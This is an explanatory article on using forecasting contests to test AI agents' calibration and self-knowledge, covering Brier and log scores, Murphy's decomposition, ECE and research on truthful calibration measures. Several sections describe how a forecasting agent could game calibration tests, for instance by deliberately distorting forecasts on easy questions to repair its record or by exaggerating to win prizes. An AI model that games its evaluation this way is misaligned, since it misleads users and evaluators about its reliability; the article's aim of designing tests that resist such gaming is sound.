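# Forecasting contests as a test of AI calibration and self-knowledge

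## What does a forecasting contest test in an AI agent?

In a forecasting contest, entrants put probabilities on future events, and an organiser scores the probabilities once the outcomes are known. The entrants used to be people, but many are now forecasting agents, which are language models that have tools such as web search, give probabilities for future events and sometimes bet on them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, counted 274 such bots in one season's tournament at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Researchers hope to learn from these bots' records whether a user can take an agent's probabilities at face value and whether the agent can tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

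In the spring of 2026 Metaculus asked its bots, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Such questions come with background, in this case on the AI company's standing with the US government, and with criteria that fix in advance what will count as Yes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describe how the platform's own bots answer. Each bot searches for news and puts a summary of it into a prompt of about thirty lines, together with the criteria and the day's date. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one way the answer could turn out No and one way Yes. It adds that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. The model must end with a probability between 0 and 100%. The bot runs the prompt five times, combines the five numbers and submits the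 result. It has an hour and a half before the question closes. No human may step in, and the rules of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* require a comment with the agent's reasoning for every forecast.

Suppose the combined forecast is a 70% chance of Yes. When the date arrives, Metaculus settles the question as Yes under its criteria and computes a score from the probabilities that the agent and the other entrants gave to Yes. An agent that said 90% scores higher than ours, and one that said 40% scores lower. If the answer had been No, the order would be reversed. (The next section gives the formulas.) Metaculus annulled 30 of that season's 327 questions and scored the other 297.

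### Calibration and discrimination

We can learn little about the agent from that one score. A forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome, because it leaves a 30% chance of No. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on scoring forecasters, points out that we do not know the "true probability" of an event, so we cannot check the forecast against that either. A single forecast is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, unless it is 0% or 100%, which one contrary event refutes.

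Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it applies to a set of forecasts rather than a single one. If an agent gave a 70% probability to forty events and twenty-eight of them happened, it was calibrated at that level. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) included this definition in the prompt, instructing the model that when it is 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time on similar questions.

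An overconfident agent states probabilities that are more extreme than the frequencies justify. For example, it says 90% on twenty questions and only fourteen of the events happen, or it keeps saying 5% and a fifth of the events happen. An underconfident agent states probabilities that are too close to 50%, such as 60% on twenty questions when seventeen of the events happen. Chance also affects these counts. If an agent says 70% on forty questions and twenty-six of the events happen, that isn't enough to show it is overconfident. Forty questions may also provide less evidence than forty independent ones would, because one piece of news can settle several of them together. Metaculus adjusts the weights of some questions for that reason.

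Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from the events that do not. A calibrated agent can have no discrimination. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament settled Yes, so an agent that answered 33% to every one would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not have helped users tell which events to expect. An agent can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example if it says 60% for every event that goes on to happen and 55% for every event that does not.

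An agent can also be well calibrated over a whole batch of questions only because its errors on different subjects cancel out. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to each of ten events in politics and ten in football, and all ten political events happen but only four of the football ones do. Fourteen of the twenty events happened, which is exactly 70%, but anyone who consults the agent about football alone gets poor advice.

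Overconfidence and underconfidence both harm people who rely on an agent's stated confidence. Suppose a shipping firm can insure a cargo against a port strike for $10,000, and a strike would cost it $100,000 without the insurance. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of a strike is above 10%. If an overconfident agent forecasts a 5% chance when strikes happen 20% of the time, the firm doesn't buy the insurance and carries an expected loss of $20,000. If an underconfident agent forecasts a 20% chance when strikes happen 5% of the time, the firm spends $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. Nel has the same two harms in mind for medicine, law and finance, where people trust wrong answers from overconfident agents and ignore correct ones from underconfident agents.

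A user with a long enough record of an agent's forecasts can correct a steady bias. If events the agent called 90% likely have consistently happened 70% of the time, the user can read its 90% as 70%. Relabelling doesn't help if the forecasts fail to discriminate between events that happen and events that don't. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws a similar contrast for the confidence ratings that models attach to their answers, between poorly calibrated ratings, which users misinterpret, and ratings that are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which are useless.

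Users of a forecasting agent often see only a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts a trial in which an agent built by the company FutureSearch took five minutes to give a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The outcome is fourteen years away, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate. Any trust in the forecast today has to rest on the agent's record on other questions, which a contest can supply. Even with that record, users have to decide what to do with the forecast. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that this decision may now be harder than producing an accurate forecast.

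### Four senses of self-knowledge

Nel's title describes calibration as models knowing what they don't know, but the word self-knowledge has at least three other uses. Psychologists use the umbrella term metacognition, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. An agent can have some metacognitive abilities and lack others.

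In the least demanding sense, self-knowledge is just calibration, meaning that the agent's stated probabilities match how often events happen. The agent that says 33% to everything has self-knowledge in this sense without any insight into itself, because it only needs to know roughly how often the answer to such questions is Yes.

Knowing in advance which of its forecasts are weak requires more of an agent, because the probability alone doesn't show this. An agent may say 50% for a fair coin toss and 50% for a local election on which it found only two stale news articles. Nobody can improve on the first forecast, but a reporter in the town could easily improve on the second. An agent with self-knowledge in this sense would flag only the election forecast as weak.

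Research on question answering measures a related ability called metacognitive sensitivity, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains as whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) train models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before they answer. A forecast of 70% is not a right or wrong answer, so a forecasting agent would instead have to predict how well its forecast will score, or how far a better-informed forecaster would depart from it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that the usual calibration measures conflate how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks what it knows. The same objection applies to forecasting, where an agent may look self-aware merely because it is good at the task.

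A contest can also test whether an agent acts on its doubts, by abstaining or betting less. An agent could flag a forecast as weak and still stake the maximum on it. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) proposes a trading agent for prediction markets and accordingly puts the step from belief to trade in its own component, so that a designer can change it without changing the forecaster. Abstention is hard for an observer to interpret, because a technical failure may look the same as caution in the record. Metaculus reports that its own bots and many others missed questions in the spring because a provider was down or a bot had formatted its answer badly.

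The last sense is recognising afterwards that one was wrong. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) uses the word self-knowledge only for this. Four agents forecast all 104 matches. About a day before a match, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and decided how much of a virtual $100 to stake. After the match, it received only the final score and had to judge its own forecast. Before Brazil played Norway, one agent gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%, and staked $40 on Brazil. Norway won 2–1. The agent labelled its forecast incorrect and wrote that it had given too much weight to the depth of Brazil's squad and missed Norway's counter-attack.

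The agent may not have made a mistake. It had given Norway one chance in five, and events that unlikely do happen. The exercise tests whether an agent admits that its pick lost, which matters if someone is going to act on what it says about itself. But an agent with perfect probabilities would lose many picks too, and it would have no reason to revise anything.

### Why future events

Researchers can study calibration with ordinary exam questions, as most early work on language models did, but the answers may be in the training data. Nel notes that a model may then look calibrated because it memorised both the facts and a fitting degree of confidence in them. An agent forecasting a future event cannot have memorised the answer, because the answer does not exist yet.

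Testers can ask about past events that happened after a model's training data ends, but this is only a partial solution. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a fixed set of such questions falls short. The set goes out of date as soon as developers release models with newer data. The date at which a model's knowledge ends is usually an estimate, and later rounds of training may add facts from after it. Developers also have a financial incentive to fit their models to the test in ways that outsiders struggle to detect. Sport has further advantages, according to Ding and colleagues. Each match has a result on a known date that hardly anyone disputes, and the betting odds provide a strong forecast for comparison.

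*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes live tests as realistic but slow. A developer who wants to compare two versions of an agent this week cannot wait for next year's elections. A backtest avoids this delay by using questions whose outcomes the tester already knows. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) proposes a backtest in which the agent answers as of a past date and may search only what was public by then. The weak point of backtests is leakage, meaning information from after the forecast date that still reaches the agent.

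An agent can't have seen the answer to a live question, but it can still copy other people's forecasts, which are often public. If it copies a good market price, it will be about as well calibrated as the market, but that calibration will reflect the traders' knowledge rather than its own. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' numbers from the bots to prevent this kind of copying.

### Three kinds of contest

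Scored question sets have the lowest stakes. In Karger and colleagues' published design, ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, drawn from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and data series such as monthly counts of protests. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the forecasts are due. Some questions settle within a week and others after ten years. Every agent has to answer every question, and the organisers fill in missing answers with the crowd's forecast or 50%, so an agent cannot express doubt by skipping a question. Nobody loses money by forecasting badly, but developers can gain or lose places on a public leaderboard, which they can cite to customers.

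Developers compete for cash in some bot tournaments. Metaculus (2026) runs three seasonal tournaments a year, each with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, and a series of two-week contests, each with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions. Entrants risk little besides their time, because sponsors such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help pay for the models that the bots run on. Mistakes can still keep them from winning prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) mentions a developer who missed out on roughly $500 because of a single bug. Bots may also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for people, but only people can win money there.

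A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) notes that the prices can often be read as a collective forecast, so 60 cents means about 60%. An agent that thinks the probability is 70% has a reason to buy at that price. It gains 40 cents if the event happens and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents trade this way on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges. Each agent had its own $10,000 account and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. It could not borrow or put more than 15% of the account into one market. A second group of agents traded at the same real prices with simulated money, much as the World Cup agents staked virtual dollars.

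When an agent loses real money, the loss falls on whoever funded the account, which may be the developer or a customer who had no part in building the agent. (The section on betting discusses whether the agent itself has anything to lose.) FutureSearch, a developer, started with a portfolio of $100,000 on Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in September that the investing app Public now lets its customers deploy AI agents to trade on real-world events.

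## How is calibration scored, and can the score be fooled?

Contests usually score each forecast by its distance from the outcome. The Brier score codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the agent gave event i, and xᵢ is the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an agent that says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

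The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gave an event probability p, the question contributes ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 0. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an agent gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.81. At 99% the score is only slightly worse, at 0.98. For the same two forecasts, the log score drops from −2.3 to −4.6. An agent that says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, and its average stays there however well it does later. On questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as a football match, the log score depends only on the probability the agent gave to the outcome that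 happened, not on how it divided the rest among the others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that scores agents on Polymarket questions, note that no other proper scoring rule has this feature.

A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score, the proof takes three lines. Suppose the agent believes that the probability is q and reports p. Its expected score is

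q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent can't change q(1 − q), so it does best by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. If it believes the probability is 70% but reports 80%, its expected score is worse by 0.01.

Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a contest used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. An agent that believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so its best forecast is 100%. Even a proper score guarantees honesty only from an agent that wants a good expected score. An agent that wants to win a prize may do better by exaggerating.

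### Calibration and discrimination inside the Brier score

An agent can get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are miscalibrated, because it can't tell which events will happen, or because the questions are hard. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these causes.

We first sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of its events happen. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the average Brier score in the group is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The second term measures how mixed the outcomes in the group are. Its average over all groups equals o(1 − o), where o is the fraction of all events that happened, minus the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and o. Putting these together gives

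Brier score = o(1 − o) + Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)²

or, in words,

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen. The calibration error is zero if every stated probability matches how often events in its group happen. Discrimination is zero if events happen equally often in every group, and it grows as the agent gets better at sorting events that happen and events that don't into different groups. The equation is exact when the forecasts in each group are identical and approximate when the groups are ranges such as 60–70%.

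Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and half of the events happen. Forecaster A says 50% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B says 90% for fifty events, of which forty happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which ten happen. B is overconfident, because its 90% events happened 80% of the time and its 10% events happened 20% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is therefore 0.10, and its calibration error in Murphy's sense is 0.10² = 0.01. But the observed frequencies in B's two groups are each thirty points from the overall frequency of 50%, so its discrimination is 0.30² = 0.09. B's Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17, which makes it a better forecaster than A, whose score is 0.25, even though B is worse calibrated.

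The table adds two forecasters who sort the questions exactly as B does but attach other numbers to the groups.

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B: 90% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| C: 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| D: 99% and 1% | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

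A user who knew B's record could get C's forecasts by reading B's 90% as 80%. The last row shows that the Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently. D, with twenty confident mistakes, is ahead of A on the Brier score but well behind on the log score. The log score's ranking is better for someone who could lose everything on a confident mistake.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a more extreme case. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry day is badly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0625, against 0.25 for a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. The paper concludes that we should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

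However, Brier scores are only comparable on the same questions. If 10% of the events in a contest happen, an agent can score 0.09 by forecasting 10% for every event. That is better than B's 0.17, even though the agent has no discrimination, because the uncertainty in its contest is only 0.09.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram shows calibration group by group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes the usual version, which has ten groups (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). If the points lie roughly on the 45-degree line, the forecaster is calibrated. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above the line on the left and below it on the right. ECE condenses the diagram into the average vertical distance from the line, weighted by group size:

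ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − oₖ|

where pₖ is now the average forecast in the group.

Nel published the figures behind such diagrams for five models on 300 questions from Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's flagship model, made 20 forecasts above 90%. They averaged 95%, but 14 of the events (70%) happened. It also made 36 forecasts below 10%, which averaged 5%, and 7 of those events (19%) happened. For forecasts of 30–40%, the average forecast almost equaled the share of events that happened. The model's overall ECE was 0.12.

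Nel does not report Murphy's terms, but they can be calculated from the group counts. Uncertainty was 0.241, calibration error 0.020 and discrimination 0.034, which gives the Brier score of 0.227 that Nel reports. Removing all of Claude's calibration error after the fact would have improved its score to about 0.207. If it had kept its miscalibration but discriminated as well as forecaster B, it would have scored about 0.17. Its bigger weakness was therefore discrimination, which ECE doesn't measure.

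An ECE can also mislead if the tester misunderstands what a model's confidence refers to. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had the worst ECE, at 0.395. Its accuracy figures imply that it answered No to about 230 of the 300 questions, yet its confidence was above 50% on 299 of them. It most likely reported confidence in its own answer, Yes or No, while the diagram treats the numbers as probabilities of Yes. Nel's other figures support this. When the model's confidence was above 90%, its answer was right 72% of the time, but the diagram shows that only 34% of those events happened. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, since its confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy was 65%, but that is an average gap of about 15 points rather than the 40 suggested by its ECE.

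ECE also depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. Suppose an agent forecasts 70% on twenty questions and fourteen of the events happen, so its ECE is 0. If it had instead forecast 70.01%, 70.02% and so on, and the tester grouped only identical forecasts, each forecast would be its own group, with a frequency of either 0 or 100%. The ECE would then be 0.42, although the forecasts are practically the same.

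*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows how expected calibration error (ECE) can penalise honesty. In its example, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An agent that knows and reports these probabilities never gives the same number twice, so its ECE is at least 1/3. An agent that always says 50% gets an ECE near 0 if there are enough questions.

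Testers avoid this problem by using wide groups, but opposite errors can cancel out in a wide group. Suppose an agent says 62% on twenty questions, of which eighteen happen, and 78% on another twenty, of which ten happen. It has given the higher probability to the events that happened less often. If all forty forecasts fall into one group for 60–80%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With groups ten points wide, it is 0.28. No grouping by probability would reveal the errors of the agent in the previous section, which said 70% on both politics and football and was too high on one and too low on the other. The tester would have to draw a separate diagram for each subject.

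The other problem with ECE is that chance inflates it. In a small group, the observed frequency almost never equals the true probability exactly, and because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated agent whose 100 forecasts are spread evenly over ten groups has an expected ECE of about 0.10, the same as the overconfident forecaster B's. With 1,000 forecasts, it would be about 0.03. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts an honest forecaster's ECE on the order of 1/√N for N forecasts, so a tester needs four times as many questions to halve it.

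The same calculation puts Claude's result in perspective. A perfectly calibrated agent making Claude's 300 forecasts would have an expected ECE of about 0.06, if the questions were independent. The reported 0.12 is twice that, so Claude probably was miscalibrated, but by less than the number suggests. Chance inflates Murphy's calibration error as well. It also inflates discrimination, and the two biases offset each other in the Brier score, which has none of its own. (How many questions a contest needs to rank two agents is a separate matter, which comes up with the live results.)

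### Repairing a bad record with easy questions

An agent can also lower its ECE on purpose. Suppose it has said 70% ten times and only five of the events happened, so its 70% group is off by twenty points. It then gets seven questions on which Yes is nearly certain, such as whether a prime minister with no challengers will still be in office tomorrow. It says 70% on all seven, though its honest forecast would be 99%, and all seven events happen. Now 12 of the 17 events in its 70% group have happened, or 71%, and the diagram no longer shows the earlier overconfidence.

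The agent has made its forecasts worse to look better calibrated. A user who asked it about any of those seven events got 70% when the agent could have said 99%. This worsens the agent's Brier score, because each of the seven forecasts received a penalty of 0.09, while an honest one would have received 0.0001.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, turn the trick into a systematic strategy. In their example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many blocks the coin won't land heads exactly half of the time, so the honest forecaster's ECE is slightly above 0. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the coin. It then says 50% on the second event if the coin landed heads, or on the third if it landed tails, and forecasts the other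 event correctly. Every block therefore adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 50% group, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is exactly 0. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

Both tricks require easy questions and a forecaster who knows the earlier outcomes, so a contest can prevent them by collecting all forecasts before any question settles. A forecaster could still use the blunter strategy of giving every question the average probability. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes, and that the same holds for the other calibration measures in use before theirs.

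### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

The agents in these examples at least knew which questions were easy, but an agent can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events.

A very crude calibration test is easy to fool. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a tester who only compares the average of all forecasts with the overall frequency of the event. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first forecast is 50%. After that, the forecaster says 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above zero. The total never gets further than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 questions the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, regardless of the outcomes. The forecaster passes even if every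 forecast after the first is completely wrong.

A full calibration test, which checks each stated probability separately, is harder to pass. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains why no fixed forecasting rule can be sure of passing it. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out the rule's next forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors at each stated probability would all go in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel.

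Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can escape this opponent by randomising. The forecaster might, for example, toss a coin to choose between announcing 30% and 60%. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the result of the next toss. Under this condition, the forecaster can randomise in a way that brings the stated probabilities as close as one likes to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of events.

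Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the technical report and publication. Hart found the shortest proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who wants a low calibration error, and a rainmaker, who wants a high one.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the actual probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain will be within five points of that range, and so within ten points of the forecast. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might choose.

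The other half of the proof is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. It applies to games in which each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the forecasting game finite. The theorem then implies that if the forecaster can keep the expected error to some level whenever it knows the rainmaker's strategy, it also has a single randomised strategy that achieves this level against every rainmaker, without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

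Hart also calculates that reaching an expected ECE of 1/n requires about n³ forecasts, so a forecaster with no knowledge can guarantee 0.10 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.05 after 8,000. A score of 0.10 is slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's in Nel's test. The minimax proof only shows that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have since described simple ones that a computer can run.

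A tournament agent would struggle to use this result. The proof assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but tournament agents answer many questions while earlier ones are still open. There is no evidence that any developer has tried it. The theorem matters because it shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated, even over thousands of forecasts, while knowing nothing about the subject.

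### Can a better test catch the ignorant forecaster?

An ignorant forecaster can also pass more demanding checks, such as calibration measured separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that such a forecaster can satisfy all checks of this kind at once, even if the list includes every check that a computer program could carry out. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews the attempts to catch such forecasters with more demanding checks.

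Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, went beyond calibration to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. He required only that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass. He showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass any such test, whatever the outcomes. The argument is the same as Hart's. A forecaster who knew how nature generates the events could pass by reporting the true probabilities, so a version of the minimax theorem gives a randomised strategy that works without that knowledge. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit for rejecting a forecaster, and Shmaya (2008) to tests that need not reach a verdict in finite time.

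These results cover tests that look only at the forecasts actually made and the outcomes. A tester with more information can do better. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must provide a complete theory in advance, giving a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A human pundit could hardly do this, but a tester with access to an AI agent's program could at least check what it would have forecast if the news had been different. Foster and Vohra point out in their review that such a test may still take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

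Limited computing power can also stop an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. The impossibility theorems prove that a passing strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it. The review describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the sequence of events encodes large numbers followed by their factors. The test runs quickly, but to pass it without knowledge, a forecaster would have to be able to factor large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

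The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with one another. According to the review, Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a simple test that tells an informed expert from an uninformed one within a fixed time, as long as one of the two is informed. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. For example, an agent's 70% forecasts might come true 90% of the time when a rival says 95%, and 40% of the time when the rival says 30%. The agent could look calibrated overall, but it evidently missed something that the rival knew. However, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the entrants knows anything, they can all pass a comparative test.

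A proper scoring rule alone doesn't overcome the impossibility results. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for coin tosses but very poor for sunrises, and a tester who sees only forecasts and outcomes may not know which kind of event was forecast. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't certify a single one. This is a strong reason to run contests rather than examine agents one at a time.

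Calibration is also easy to achieve for informed forecasters, because a user can relabel their forecasts, as the previous section described. Foster and Hart prove that this works even while the record is still growing. The user replaces each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, the new forecasts' Brier score is lower than the original forecasts' score by at least the original forecasts' calibration error, even if the bias changes over time or an adversary chooses the outcomes.

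### Calibration measures that don't reward lying

Some researchers have tried to design a calibration score under which honesty is the best strategy. Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty, at least approximately, by reporting them. They found that ECE and the other established calibration measures fail this test by a wide margin. Proper scores such as the Brier score are perfectly truthful, but they don't measure calibration, since an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 no matter how many tosses there are.

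Their own measure changes ECE in two ways. A forecast's weight varies only gradually with the stated probability, so 70.01% and 70.02% no longer fall into unrelated groups. The measure also scores random subsets of the questions and averages the results. This second change defeats the strategy from the three-event blocks, which cancels each coin toss with an easy question, because a random subset often includes only one of the two. Under this measure, the honest forecaster's penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable penalty.

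Hartline and colleagues removed the remaining incentive to lie in contests that collect all forecasts before any outcome is known. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the forecasts into two groups at a boundary between 0 and 100%. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible boundaries.

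In the 100-question example, forecaster A's error is 0. For B, any boundary between 10% and 90% separates the two groups of forecasts. The fifty forecasts of 90% add up to 45 expected events, and 40 happened, a difference of 5. The fifty forecasts of 10% add up to 5 expected events, and 10 happened, a difference of −5. The squares of these differences sum to 50, and dividing by 100² gives 0.005. Any other boundary leaves all the forecasts in one group, where the differences cancel and the error is 0. Since 80% of boundaries lie between 10% and 90%, B's average error over all boundaries is 0.004.

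The usual grouped measures divide each group's squared total by the size of the group, so chance contributes less when the forecasts sit in fewer, larger groups. An agent can therefore gain by bunching its forecasts. The new measure leaves out that division, so chance contributes the same amount however the agent groups its forecasts, provided the events are independent. The proof that honesty is optimal depends on this. Bunching no longer helps, but an agent that gives the true average probability to every question in a fixed set can still tie with one that reports each probability exactly. The measure is truthful about calibration and, like ECE, it ranks A above B.

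Many contests release questions over months, so agents see some outcomes before they make their later forecasts. Gokul and colleagues prove that in this setting no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be perfectly truthful. For example, a contest might have twenty fair coin tosses followed by twenty events that are certain to happen. About one time in a million, all twenty coins land tails, and a forecaster that honestly gave heads a 50% chance each time has no successes. If it then dishonestly says 50% for each of the certain events, it ends up with twenty successes in forty forecasts, and a measure that rewards looking calibrated will reward it for doing so.

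Because such histories are so rare, a modified calibration measure can make the incentive to lie tiny. Gokul and colleagues start from an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for the error that chance would produce, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. With many questions, an honest forecaster then does almost exactly as well as the best strategic one. The Brier score helps because it is a proper score, which penalizes the agent for every forecast it distorts.

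### Which measures to report together

Contest organisers should publish a proper score together with Murphy's calibration error and discrimination, all computed on the same questions. ECE alone gives forecaster A a perfect result and can't distinguish an honest agent from one that repairs its record with easy questions. The Brier score ranks A and B correctly, but it doesn't show that events B gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time. Organisers should also publish the uncertainty of the question set, because a score of 0.17 means little to readers who don't know how many of the events happened.

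The proper score should be compared with that of a rival forecast on the same questions, such as another agent's or the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that Murphy's terms can also be used to break down an agent's edge over the market. The uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels out, so the edge equals the agent's advantage in discrimination plus its advantage in calibration. An agent with a positive edge may know something that the traders don't or have corrected a bias in the price.

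ECE and the reliability diagram are still useful to anyone deciding whether to take an agent's 90% at face value. To make them interpretable, the organisers should state how they grouped the forecasts, how many are in each group, and what ECE a perfectly calibrated agent would get by chance alone. Separate diagrams for major subjects would show whether errors cancel between them. If agents know their own record during the contest, the log of individual forecasts also matters, because it can show whether an agent gave 70% to events that every other entrant considered certain.

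## How can one test whether an agent knows which of its forecasts to trust?

Every probability forecast implies an expected score. If an agent believes that an event has probability p and reports p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 90% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. We can therefore average these expected scores across an agent's forecasts and compare the result with its actual average score.

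Forecaster B in the 100-question example always said 90% or 10%, so it expected a Brier score of 0.09. It got 0.17, which means it was much less reliable than its probabilities implied. The statistician David Spiegelhalter devised a test of whether such a gap could be due to chance:

z = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[ Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ]

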